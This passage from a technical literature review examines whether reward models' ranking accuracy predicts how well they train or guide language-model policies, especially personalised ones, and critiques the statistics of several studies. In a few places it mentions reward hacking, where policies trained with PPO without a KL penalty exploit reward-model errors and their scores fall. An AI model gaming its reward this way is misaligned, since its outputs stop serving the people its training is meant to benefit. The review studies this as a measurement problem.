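The narrow range is not the whole explanation, because the same nine reward models' scores correlate at 0.71 with the best-of-16 results (though only 0.35 without the lowest scorer). PPO seems to reduce differences that best-of-N preserves. The reporting may reduce them further, since Malik and colleagues give the best checkpoint from several training runs for each reward model, which hides any later decline from reward hacking.

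Other experiments fit the same pattern. *R-Align* (2026) tested generative reward models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Their accuracies on one benchmark all lay between about 73% and 76%, and accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the trained policies' performance. The correlation was 0.95 for a score that also included a check of the reasoning.

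Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, compared a more varied set of ten reward models, trained on 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs. They tested whether a small classifier could detect qualities such as harmlessness or verbosity from a reward model's internal representation of a response, rather than measuring ranking accuracy. For all six qualities, the classifier's accuracy correlated above 0.8 with the policy's win rate after PPO.

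### On-policy and off-policy reward models

Razin and colleagues used "on-policy" for pairs of responses that the policy had written, whereas Malik and colleagues use it for reward models. Their on-policy reward models start from the same line of models as the policy and were trained on prompts similar to those used in PPO. Tulu 3 8B SFT is a further-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, so a reward model built on it or its successors can count as on-policy. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat version of the same base model, is off-policy. The off-policy group in the table also includes two reward models that start from Tulu but were trained only on Skywork, a preference dataset with different prompts.

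The mismatch hurt PPO training more than a low benchmark score did. The highest-scoring of the 17 reward models, an off-policy one at 72.6, raised the policy's average only from 54.1 to 54.5, while an on-policy one that scored 41.4 raised it to 56.4. The five off-policy reward models ranked in the same order in best-of-16 as on the benchmark, but in exactly the reverse order after PPO. Five models that differ in both origin and training data can't establish a rule, but they show that a reward model can be good at selecting a policy's responses and poor at training that policy.

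Malik and colleagues found that lowering the KL weight did not close the gap and that the same pattern held on other benchmarks. They advise developers to train a reward model from their own policy's base, using a top reward model's recipe, instead of using the finished model. It is unclear why the mismatch does so much damage, though they did find that reward models slightly favour text from their own model family. Razin and colleagues' theory also implies that the best reward model depends on the policy.

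### The test pairs can make or break the correlation

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the golden model that labelled the test pairs also later judged the policies, on the same prompts. Frick and colleagues' best predictor had a similar advantage, because its test pairs came from the same site as the final votes. RewardBench lacked this advantage in their study because its labels came from other sources and many of its wrong answers were artificial.

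Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied how to choose the response pairs for testing reward models in mathematics, where responses can be judged by whether the answer is correct. They ran best-of-64 with 14 reward models and PPO with nine or ten, depending on the policy. Existing benchmarks predicted the results of these runs poorly, so they tried 16 ways of building a test from the same kind of problems.

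They compared each test mainly with a quantity they call the degree of overoptimisation, γ. Let f be the true reward when the truth itself selects the best of N responses, and g the true reward when the reward model selects. As N grows, the policy moves further from its starting point, and

γ = ∫ |f − g| / ∫ f

is the area between the two curves as a share of the area under the ideal one. A perfect reward model has a γ of 0. In most cases γ predicted the results of best-of-N and PPO well, but measuring it takes over 500,000 scorings for each reward model, so a cheap test that tracks it would be useful. These are some of the results for one policy, where r² is the share of the variation in γ that a test accounts for:

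| Correct solution | Incorrect solutions | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One from GPT-4 before RLHF, as in RewardBench | 0.03 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | The same | 0.18 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o answer in different styles | 0.21 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

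The reward models are the same in every row. In the first test, human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens and incorrect ones were typically much longer, so a reward model could do well just by favouring short answers. Changing the style of one wrong answer added little because the mistake stayed the same.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found a similar contrast outside mathematics. It used 17 reward models to train one policy with GRPO, an algorithm related to PPO. Accuracy on a multilingual version of RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on CARE, the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60%.

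Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from taking all the test responses from the policy itself. The correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N and rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65. The quality of the responses mattered more. Best-of-N results were easiest to predict from pairs of a middling and a poor response, and PPO results from pairs of a very good and a middling one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy towards responses with high golden rewards, so mistakes about those responses matter more.

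*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) keeps the pairs unchanged but weights each ranking error by how much it would harm policy-gradient training. Across three model families, the weighted score usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### Stronger optimisation is harder to predict

Best-of-N moves the output away from the starting policy by a KL divergence of

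log N − (N − 1)/N,

which is 1.8 for N = 16, 2.5 for N = 32 and 6.2 for N = 1,280. Wen and colleagues' main experiments therefore put far more pressure on the reward model than ordinary best-of-N does, and their PPO runs had no KL penalty. Frick and colleagues used DPO on a fixed set of responses from the starting policy, so the policy had no chance to find new text that its reward model wrongly liked. They warn that PPO may need different things from a reward model.

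Wen and colleagues' results with a KL penalty mostly support this explanation. As the penalty's weight rose from 0 to 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, the Spearman correlation went from 0.48 to 0.50, 0.67 and 0.63. But the correlation without a penalty was 0.61 in their main experiment, so the figures are noisy.

However, accuracy predicted the results of best-of-1280 better than those of PPO, so KL divergence is not the only factor that matters. This may be because PPO changes the policy step by step, so each update affects the next. Kim and colleagues found a related difference on problems with several correct and incorrect solutions. A strict score that required the correct solutions to beat every incorrect one predicted best-of-N results well, but a plain average over all the pairs was a better predictor for PPO.

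Wen and colleagues also worked out what to expect if a reward model were simply the truth plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. Their equations, which they solved numerically, reduce to

s = cos²(π · (1 − accuracy)),

where π is the number 3.14…, and s is the share of a high reward that is real. At 60% accuracy s is about 0.1, at 75% it is 0.5, and at 90% it is 0.9. If best-of-N finds a response that the reward model puts 4 points above average, then at 75% accuracy its true advantage is 2 points on average. In this model, accuracy tells a developer everything, and more optimisation never makes the expected result worse.

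Real runs did not always follow the formula. For some golden models, the golden reward hardly ever fell as N grew. For others, it fell noticeably with nearly every proxy, even though the accuracies were similar. The errors in those cases must have been concentrated among the responses the proxy scored highest rather than being independent noise, as in the earlier example of best-of-64 with a 96%-accurate reward model.

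### What carries over to a single user

All the main experiments had something outside the tested reward model to serve as the truth.

| Study | Reward models | Optimisation | Truth | Correlation with the reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 combinations | Best-of-1280; PPO | Another reward model | 0.75; 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Visitors' votes | 0.77 |
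| Malik and colleagues | 113; 12 on-policy | Best-of-16; PPO | Standard tests | 0.87; 0.88 |
| Kim and colleagues | 14; 9 or 10 | Best-of-64; PPO | Correct maths answers | Weak for existing benchmarks |
| Wang and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Win rates | Above 0.8 |

Ana's taste in summaries can't be checked against a correct answer, as a maths solution can, and other people's votes can't replace hers. Frick and colleagues needed about 2,000 comparisons per policy to get a margin of 10 points, far more than one person is likely to make.

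Some of the clearest results also come from tasks where personal taste matters least. Malik and colleagues built their benchmark around responses that are objectively right or wrong, partly to avoid subjective preferences. Kim and colleagues chose mathematics because disagreement between people might have obscured the results on other tasks. When they turned to safety, with GPT-4o-mini judging the responses, the linear correlation between their test and the results was no longer significant, although the rank correlation was still above 0.6. A correlation of 0.87 for general reward models is therefore weak evidence that personalised ones would do as well.

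The practical lessons should carry over better because they concern how optimisation works, not what people like. A large difference in accuracy between two personalised reward models probably predicts a difference in the generated text, but a two-point difference may not. Test pairs should come from several language models, and the responses in each pair should not be easy to tell apart by length. Anyone who uses PPO should be wary of a reward model built on a different base model from the policy. None of these studies tested reward-guided decoding, so they don't show how well accuracy predicts its results.

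Frick and colleagues' advice about weak domains is harder to follow when evaluating a reward model for one user. If Ana has 50 held-out pairs spread over six kinds of request, each kind has about eight. An accuracy of 80% on eight pairs has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so an apparent weak spot in her reward model could easily be due to chance.

Wen and colleagues' method would be easier to adapt. A researcher could use one reward model to stand in for Ana, take a few dozen choices from it, fit a personalised reward model to them and measure the regret exactly. But this simulation would leave out any preferences of Ana's that a reward model can't express, and any inconsistency in how she applies them. *Personalized RewardBench* directly compares personalised reward models' accuracy with their best-of-N and PPO results, but it also needs a substitute for the user's own verdict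 on the new text.

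## Experiments on personalised reward models

Two studies have tested whether ranking accuracy predicts which reward models will guide a policy well towards individual users' preferences. In December 2025, Rezk and colleagues concluded that accuracy "fails catastrophically" as a way to choose a personalised reward model. In April 2026, *Personalized RewardBench* called accuracy on its own test pairs "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model steers a policy. Yet the two papers report correlations of similar size, each calculated from very few reward models.

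### Policy accuracy

Policy accuracy checks whether the combined score used in reward-guided decoding, and not just the reward, favours the response the user chose. For a user with n held-out pairs,

policy accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[s(x, y⁺) > s(x, y⁻)],

where the score of a response is a sum over its tokens,

s(x, y) = Σ [log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + λ · rₖ(x, y₁, …, yₜ)].

Suppose Ana chose one three-token response over another. The reward model scores her choice 0.1, 0.2 and 2.1 after its successive tokens, and the other response 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4. Ranking accuracy compares only the final scores, 2.1 and 0.4, so the pair counts as correct. Policy accuracy compares combined scores, which add λ times the sum of a response's token scores to its log-probability under the policy. If the log-probabilities are −9 and −6, and λ = 1, the combined scores are −9 + 2.4 = −6.6 and −6 + 1.1 = −4.9, so the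 pair counts as wrong. With λ = 5, they are 3.0 and −0.5, and the pair counts as correct.

A reward model can therefore do worse on policy accuracy because it misjudges unfinished text or because its rewards are too small to outweigh the policy's tendencies. To limit the second problem, Rezk and colleagues chose λ separately for each trained reward model. In the two experiments below, they took the value that gave the highest policy accuracy on held-out pairs from the training users and tested it on new users.

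Policy accuracy still only ranks ready-made responses, so Rezk and colleagues tested generated text separately, with a dataset called Pref-LaMP.

### Reddit summaries: two tastes

TLDR is a set of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. Rezk and colleagues used a version in which users have one of two opposing preferences about style. They trained reward models on 10 users with about 2,100 pairs each and adapted them to 31 new users with 100 pairs each. The reward models had 135 million parameters and guided three policies from the same family, SmolLM2.

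| Reward model | Ranking accuracy (%) | Policy accuracy, 135M policy | 360M | 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| MPU-Avg | 77.8 | 52.9 | 53.0 | 52.9 |
| MPU | 76.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 | 55.1 |
| Global | 73.7 | 58.8 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| VPL | 68.7 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.7 |
| PReF | 65.3 | 46.7 | 49.6 | 49.7 |
| GenARM | 53.7 | 53.1 | 61.6 | 62.6 |
| Global, averaged over tokens | 38.7 | 53.1 | 61.3 | 62.5 |
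| None (unguided policy) | – | 62.0 | 61.6 | 64.6 |

LoRe ranked 82.6% of the new users' pairs correctly and had a policy accuracy of about 81% with every policy. MPU, a simple baseline that gives each user a separate small network, ranked 76.8% correctly, but its policy accuracy was only 50% to 55%, little better than guessing. VPL's ranking accuracy was 8 points lower than MPU's, but its policy accuracy was 6 to 10 points higher.

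Rezk and colleagues measured the relationship with Kendall's τ. This takes every pair of methods and subtracts the share that the two measures put in opposite orders from the share they put in the same order. The results for the three policies were 0.31, 0.08 and 0.09. Eight methods make 28 pairs, so a τ of 0.08 means roughly 15 pairs in the same order and 13 in opposite orders. (The averages in the table give 0.21, −0.14 and −0.14, probably because the published figures use individual training runs.)

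LoRe strongly influences these figures because it comes first on both measures. Without it, the averages in the table give τ = −0.05, −0.52 and −0.52, but seven methods are too few to establish that better ranking makes guidance worse either. Including PAL could also have changed the result. It had the highest ranking accuracy, 87.0%, but the correlations leave it out because it does not support reward-guided decoding.

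Some of the policy accuracies reflect the policy more than the reward model. GenARM and the token-averaged global model differ by 15 points in ranking accuracy but by no more than 0.3 points in policy accuracy. Their rewards were probably so small that the policy's log-probabilities decided nearly every pair. LoRe's result seems to reflect the reward model more than the policy, since changing the policy hardly changed it.

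### PRISM: one pair per user

PRISM's conversations cover many subjects and kinds of disagreement. Rezk and colleagues trained reward models with 0.5 billion parameters on 1,232 PRISM users, adapted them to 139 new users, and used them to guide four Qwen2.5 policies. Measuring policy accuracy takes a lot of computation, so they measured it on a single pair from each new user. They also report ranking accuracy on the new users' full test set.

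| Reward model | Ranking accuracy, 139 pairs (%) | Ranking accuracy, full test set | Policy accuracy, 0.5B policy | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 77.9 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 64.5 |
| PReF | 74.3 | 62.7 | 57.3 | 59.0 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| PAL | 70.7 | 62.5 | – | – | – | – |
| VPL | 68.4 | 60.3 | 66.4 | 65.7 | 64.0 | 63.8 |
| LoRe-Alt | 67.2 | 60.3 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
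| LoRe | 66.0 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.6 |
| Global, averaged over tokens | 62.1 | 59.2 | 62.6 | 62.4 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| MPU-Avg | 60.4 | 49.1 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 | 56.4 |
| MPU | 52.8 | 49.7 | 59.5 | 60.4 | 57.6 | 58.0 |

(LoRe-Alt is LoRe with a different training schedule, which updates the shared reward functions and the users' weights in turn.)

The global reward model ranked pairs better than every personalised one. Kendall's τ between ranking accuracy and policy accuracy was again low, from 0.17 to 0.29. PReF beat MPU by almost 22 points in ranking accuracy but had lower policy accuracy with three of the four policies.

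With only 139 pairs, the standard error at an accuracy of 65% is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 139), or about 4 points. The pairs also seem to have been unusually easy, since all nine reward models scored lower on the full test set, the global model by 13 points. The global model still came first on the full set, but its lead over PReF shrank from 3.6 points to 1.8.

Rezk and colleagues describe VPL as a complete inversion, with the highest policy accuracy despite a ranking accuracy 9.5 points below the global model's. In their results, however, VPL has the highest policy accuracy only for the two smaller policies, where it leads by 1.9 and 1.2 points. The global model is ahead for the two larger policies. A lead of 1.9 points on 139 pairs amounts to fewer than three pairs.

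The small sample may also hide some of the relationship. The averages for the 139 pairs give τ = 0.14, 0.21, 0.36 and 0.43, from the smallest policy to the largest. Replacing the ranking accuracies with the full-set figures raises each value by 0.07. With eight methods, τ must reach about 0.64 to be significant at the 5% level, so none of these values is close to significant. They don't rule out a strong relationship either. The highest Pearson correlation Rezk and colleagues found on PRISM was 0.48, with the 7B policy. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, which includes the 0.77 that Frick and colleagues found for general reward models.

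In the table, the global model's policy accuracy is 64.5% with each of the four policies, so its rewards rather than the policies probably determined the result for nearly every pair. If so, the drop from 77.9% must come from adding up its scores for unfinished responses, which it was not trained on.

### How length distorts policy accuracy

The unguided policy is not a fair baseline for the guided ones, because Rezk and colleagues divide its log-probability by the length of the response but leave the guided score as a total. For example, if two summaries have 10 and 30 tokens and average log-probabilities of −2 and −1.5, the long one has the higher average but the short one has the higher total (−20 against −45). The guided score can therefore rank a pair differently from the unguided one even with λ = 0, when the reward has no effect.

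On TLDR, every method except LoRe had lower policy accuracy than the unguided policy, although GenARM was 0.01 points behind with the 360M policy. Rezk and colleagues interpret such results as a failure to adapt the policy. Some of the shortfall may be due to length alone, especially if the two user preferences are for long and short summaries, as in the Reddit data used with PAL.

Adding up rewards also makes policy accuracy depend on an arbitrary constant. Adding 2 to all of a model's rewards changes neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor the ranking accuracy. It doesn't change the text produced by reward-guided decoding either, since every candidate token gains the same amount. But with λ = 1, it adds 20 to the short summary's total and 60 to the long one's. The totals change from −20 and −45 to 0 and 15, so the long summary now scores higher.

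This could weaken the correlation with ranking accuracy even where guidance works well. Dividing each score by the response's length would fix both problems.

### Earlier results that did not hold up

The poor results of personalised reward models on PRISM contradict the papers that introduced some of them. Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe ranked 71.0% of new users' PRISM pairs correctly, compared with 61.0% for a global model. LoRe was also as accurate for new users as for those in its training data, whereas PAL's accuracy fell from 70.8% for training users to 59.0% for new ones. According to Rezk and colleagues, LoRe's published code does not reproduce the PRISM results because of problems in how it prepares the data.

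Bose and colleagues built LoRe on top of an existing reward model. When Rezk and colleagues tested LoRe, they trained a much smaller model from scratch and left out a term that keeps LoRe-Alt close to the existing model. LoRe may do better with a stronger starting point. On real annotators' choices between Reddit summaries, Bose and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for LoRe, 66.7% for new users against 64.3% for the global model.

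Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on PRISM, but they replaced the participants' own choices with choices simulated by a language model. They did this because PReF needs many users to judge the same pair, and PRISM's participants each had their own conversations. Rezk and colleagues examined the released data and found 90,450 synthetic labels, 50 for each of 1,809 pairs. The code shows that GPT-4o-mini produced them from descriptions of the users. Rezk and colleagues' own version of PRISM has about 27,000 training pairs, all with real choices.

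Simulated users probably follow their descriptions more consistently than people follow their own tastes, which would make simulated users easier to predict. But Rezk and colleagues also had to change PReF so that it could score one response at a time, and PReF's method of finding starting values works less well when only one person has judged each pair. Their results are evidence of how well a modified PReF works with sparse human data, but they don't show that the original experiment was wrong.

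### A benchmark built from rubrics

*Personalized RewardBench* uses test pairs in which the two answers differ in whether they address what a particular user needs. Its 2,830 questions, one per user, come from LaMP-QA, a dataset of posts from the StackExchange forums. The people who asked them also explained at length what they wanted to know. LaMP-QA includes a rubric for each question, a list of about five points that a good answer should address. A language model wrote each rubric from the asker's explanation, and people checked it.

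Gemini 3 Flash then wrote two answers to each question. It was given the user's earlier posts both times, but was told to cover the rubric's points in the chosen answer and avoid them in the rejected one. In one example, a bored PhD student asks whether to tell their supervisor. The rubric includes communicating with the supervisor and finding a middle ground. The chosen answer recommends talking openly with the supervisor and proposing a change of methods. The rejected answer advises the student to move towards more interesting topics and never mentions the supervisor.

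Human annotators gave the chosen answers about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the rubric, and the rejected ones about 1.5. The gap in general quality was smaller. Average helpfulness was 4.9 or higher for the chosen answers and 4.3 to 4.6 for the rejected ones. Style also differed a little. A simple classifier that used only the frequencies of function words, such as "the" and "of", distinguished chosen from rejected answers 61% to 65% of the time. A reward model can therefore rank some pairs correctly from general quality or style, without using any information about the user's preferences.

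Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written all the answers, reached the highest accuracy, 75.94%, in lifestyle, one of the three subject areas. With the rubric in its prompt, the same model reached 98% to 99%, so the pairs are not ambiguous once the user's needs are known. Most of the tests gave the reward models no information about the user, because simply adding the user's earlier posts tended to make them less accurate. The 75.94% is therefore the best result for models that have to guess what a typical person with that question would want.

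With a three-billion-parameter base model and no user profile, two reward models designed for personalisation, VPL and PAL, scored lower than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. VPL scored 54% to 57% and PAL 57% to 62%, compared with 69% to 71% for Bradley-Terry. With an eight-billion-parameter base, VPL beat the Bradley-Terry model in two of the three areas. VPL and PAL normally learn from several choices by the same user, but each user here had asked only one question, so the researchers had to adapt both methods.

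### Does the benchmark predict better answers?

The researchers tested whether accuracy on these pairs predicts the quality of new answers. They used six general-purpose reward models from the Skywork and InternLM2 families, none of which saw a user profile. They used each one to pick the best of 16 answers from the same small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and to train that policy with PPO. A larger Qwen model then scored the answers against the same rubrics that defined the test pairs.

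| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Best-of-16 score (rank) | PPO score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9 | 0.226 (1) | 0.333 (1) |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5 | 0.187 (5) | 0.142 (4) |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9 | 0.190 (3) | 0.165 (3) |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8 | 0.190 (4) | 0.093 (5) |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9 | 0.179 (6) | 0.077 (6) |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4 | 0.219 (2) | 0.329 (2) |
| None | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |

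InternLM2 1.8B ranked last in accuracy, only a little better than guessing, but second in both downstream tests, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have rejected it first.

Spearman's ρ measures how closely two rankings agree. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

For best-of-16, the squared differences add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/210 = 0.257. For PPO they add up to 22, and ρ = 0.371. These are the values the paper reports.

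Six models can appear in 720 orders, and only 12 of those give a ρ of 0.886 or more, the smallest value that is significant at the 5% level. A random order would give a ρ of at least 0.257 about one time in three, and at least 0.371 about one time in four.

The result also depends heavily on InternLM2 1.8B. Without it, ρ would be 0.70 for best-of-16 and 0.90 for PPO, although with five models even 0.90 is not significant. The best-of-16 results also vary by subject, with ρ at −0.49 for arts, 0.14 for lifestyle and 0.26 for society. The paper lists the six accuracies again in a test of whether rewording the answers matters, and some of the figures for the original answers are different. Skywork 8B has 62.0% there instead of 68.5%. With the second set of accuracies, ρ for best-of-16 would be 0.43.

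*Personalized RewardBench* puts more weight on NDCG, which depends mainly on whether a ranking gets the top places right. With six models, a ranking that puts the best one first gets an NDCG of at least 0.90, however badly it orders the other five. The benchmark's values, 0.918 for best-of-16 and 0.927 for PPO, are only slightly above that minimum. The benchmark did put the best model first, which a random order would do one time in six.

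The paper also compares its benchmark with an older one from *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), which selects pairs from Chatbot Arena and PRISM that seem suitable for personalisation. The older pairs gave lower ρ values, between 0.03 and 0.14, but with six models the best-of-16 gap between 0.09 and 0.26 amounts to a few changes of rank.

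### Why more test pairs don't help

The researchers use confidence intervals to address the small number of models. They tested each reward model on 767 to 1,074 pairs per subject, so its accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points. They conclude that the rankings are robust and not due to random variation.

These intervals show how precisely the test measured each reward model's accuracy, but not whether accurate models generally produce better answers. Testing each reward model on a million pairs would still leave only six points for calculating the correlation between accuracy and answer quality.

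The intervals also leave some of the accuracy ranking uncertain. Four of the six models have average accuracies between 65.9% and 68.5%, and their intervals overlap in every subject. Only InternLM2 1.8B, the model that contradicts the claim, is clearly separate from the rest.

### PPO without a KL penalty

A further weakness of the PPO results is that the researchers set the weight of the KL penalty to zero, so nothing in the objective held the policy near its starting point. Two of the six trained policies had a lower average score than the untrained one. Of the 18 scores for individual subjects, 7 were lower than the untrained policy's. With InternLM2 20B, the arts score fell from 0.123 to 0.007. With Skywork 8B, the lifestyle score rose from 0.148 to 0.361, while the society score fell from 0.138 to 0.022.

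These falls look like reward hacking. With swings this large, it is doubtful that a second set of training runs would rank the models in the same order. A developer would normally use a KL penalty and stop training before the answers got worse. The ranking here may partly reflect how well each reward model withstands extreme optimisation, which matters less in ordinary use.

Another possible cause is that all six reward models start from a different base model than the Qwen policy. Malik and colleagues' reward models with such a mismatch also gave poor results with PPO. *Personalized RewardBench* has no matched reward models, so it can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of the mismatch.

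### P-GenRM: better ranking and a better policy

A few papers on personalised reward models report both ranking and generation results. Shenfeld and colleagues found that as users answered more questions, PReF ranked pairs better and its responses won more comparisons. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent example.

P-GenRM is a language model that explains its scores. It reads three of a user's past choices and describes what the person seems to want in the current situation. It then turns this description into weighted criteria and scores each response against them. For a question about music, it might give most weight to specific recommendations, while for one about moral responsibility it might give more weight to openness to different views. To reduce noise, it can repeat this process and average the scores, including some based on similar users' choices.

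Zhang and colleagues tested it on the benchmark from *SynthesizeMe!*:

| Reward model (8B) | Chatbot Arena pairs (%) | PRISM pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VPL | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| PAL | 57.3 | 56.7 |
| Bradley-Terry, not personalised | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.8 | 62.8 |
| P-GenRM | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| P-GenRM, averaged over 24 scorings | 75.9 | 68.1 |

VPL and PAL did worse than a model with no information about the user, as they had on PRISM in Rezk and colleagues' experiment. P-GenRM did better, so the problem seems to be with particular methods rather than personalisation itself.

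Zhang and colleagues then used P-GenRM to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a policy. Three language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated from 1 to 5 how well its responses suited each user. The average rose from 2.95 before training to 3.32 with DPO and 3.35 with GRPO. Two larger models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, scored 3.16 and 3.21 without this training. No users rated the responses, so the judges had to infer what each person would like.

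The experiment shows that a reward model with good ranking accuracy can improve a policy, at least according to these judges. It doesn't establish that better ranking caused the improvement, because Zhang and colleagues compared the trained policies only with untrained ones. They did not train any policies with the Bradley-Terry model or SynthesizeMe, which might have raised the ratings just as much. The confidence intervals don't resolve this either, because they come from repeating the evaluation five times, not from training several policies.

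Zhang and colleagues could easily have made the missing comparison by training the same policy with each of their reward models, which had accuracies of 57% to 73% on the Chatbot Arena pairs.

### How many reward models would be enough

Expressed as Spearman's ρ, the results of the two studies are hard to tell apart.

| Experiment | Reward models | Compared with ranking accuracy | ρ | ρ needed for significance |
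|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rezk and colleagues, TLDR | 8 | Policy accuracy | 0.09 to 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Rezk and colleagues, PRISM | 8 | Policy accuracy | 0.25 to 0.43 | 0.74 |
| *Personalized RewardBench*, best-of-16 | 6 | Rubric score of new answers | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| *Personalized RewardBench*, PPO | 6 | Rubric score of new answers | 0.37 | 0.89 |

Rezk and colleagues consider values like these far too low for a developer to choose a reward model with confidence. *Personalized RewardBench* compares them with those of an older benchmark and finds them higher. The experiments also measure different things. Rezk and colleagues used mostly personalised reward models and, in these two experiments, no generated text, whereas *Personalized RewardBench* scored generated text but used six reward models that were not personalised.

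A standard approximation gives the number of reward models a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the 5% level:

n ≈ 3 + (2.8 / arctanh r)².

| True correlation | Reward models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.4 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.75 | 12 |

If the true correlation were 0.75, as strong as in some experiments on general reward models, a study with eight reward models would detect it only about 60% of the time, and one with six about 40%. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that ranking accuracy is useless.

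Larger studies are feasible. Malik and colleagues used best-of-16 to compare 113 general reward models, and personalised reward models can be small and quick to train. Researchers could train each method with several base models and different amounts of data per user, although variants of one method would provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated methods. Until someone does this, the evidence from personalised alignment is about as consistent with a correlation of zero as with one of 0.7.

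## Comparing generated text with what the user wrote

In a third experiment by Rezk and colleagues, language models wrote titles for scientific papers from their abstracts, and the researchers compared each title with the author's own. Reward models that ranked pairs more accurately did not lead to titles closer to the authors' own. For language models with 3 billion parameters or more, putting some of the author's earlier papers in the prompt worked better than using any of the reward models. This is the most direct evidence that ranking accuracy is a poor guide to generation quality, but most of the reward models seem to have barely affected the titles, which weakens this evidence.

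### ROUGE and BERTScore

Rezk and colleagues measured behavioural fidelity in three ways.

ROUGE-1 counts the words that two texts share, in any order. Precision is the share of the generated words that also appear in the user's text, and recall is the share of the user's words that appear in the generated text. The score combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose Ana's paper is called "When Short Summaries Win: Ranking from Sparse Feedback", and a policy generates the title "A Method for Ranking Short Summaries from Sparse Feedback" from its abstract. The two titles share six words: ranking, short, summaries, from, sparse and feedback. The policy's title has nine words, so precision is 6/9, or 0.67. Ana's has eight, so recall is 6/8, or 0.75. ROUGE-1 is then 0.71, or 71 on a scale of 0 to 100.

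ROUGE-L takes word order into account by using the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that sequence is "short summaries from sparse feedback", because "ranking" comes after "short summaries" in Ana's text and before it in the policy's. Five words match instead of six, so the score falls to 59.

BERTScore also gives credit for similar meanings. A language model turns every token of both titles into a vector that depends on the token's context. Each token in the policy's title is paired with the most similar token in Ana's, and the average similarity is the precision. Pairing in the other direction gives the recall. If the policy had written "brief" instead of "short", ROUGE-1 would count no match for that word, but BERTScore would still give most of the credit. Even unrelated texts tend to get fairly high BERTScores, so the differences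 between systems are usually small.

If a generated title and the user's own title are each ten words long, every word they share adds 10 points to the ROUGE-1 score. A half-point rise in a system's average then means it matched about one more word in every 20 titles.

### How Pref-LaMP is built

LaMP is a benchmark of personalised language tasks, and its fifth task, LaMP-5, is writing titles for papers. Each user is a researcher with a history of abstracts and titles. Rezk and colleagues made these into a preference dataset, Pref-LaMP, in three steps:

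1. Convert every abstract into a vector that represents its content.
2. For each paper, find others with similar abstracts and pick one of them.
3. Treat the paper's own title as the chosen response and the other paper's title as the rejected one.

The dataset is built on the assumption that authors would prefer the title they gave a paper to the title of a similar paper, but nobody chose between the two.

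The researchers first had a language model write the rejected titles. Simple classifiers could then pick out the chosen title by spotting traces of machine writing, without learning anything about preferences, so the researchers switched to rejected titles written by people.

The reward models had 0.5 billion parameters. They were trained on 485 users and adapted to 126 new users, with about 49 pairs per user in both groups. They guided four Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For comparison, the same policies also generated titles either without personalisation or with in-context learning. The in-context prompts contained eight of the user's earlier pairs, chosen at random or retrieved by similarity.

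### Results with the 7B policy

| Method | Ranking accuracy (%) | Policy accuracy (%) | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 85.0 | 69.1 | 45.96 | 40.15 | 70.75 |
| LoRe-Alt | 85.0 | 66.5 | 41.07 | 35.66 | 69.10 |
| Global, averaged over tokens | 84.7 | 78.4 | 38.91 | 33.43 | 68.96 |
| GenARM | 83.9 | 72.1 | 45.17 | 39.18 | 70.52 |
| MPU-Avg | 67.3 | 64.0 | 45.92 | 40.14 | 70.75 |
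| LoRe | 65.6 | 71.0 | 45.97 | 40.16 | 70.75 |
| MPU | 65.3 | 64.8 | 45.56 | 39.78 | 70.45 |
| PReF | 51.5 | 70.0 | 45.82 | 40.01 | 70.71 |
| VPL | 43.6 | 67.8 | 37.57 | 32.64 | 67.53 |
| No personalisation | – | – | 45.46 | 39.23 | 70.20 |
| In-context, random examples | – | 74.7 | 47.42 | 42.24 | 71.54 |
| In-context, retrieved examples | – | – | 48.90 | 43.81 | 72.20 |

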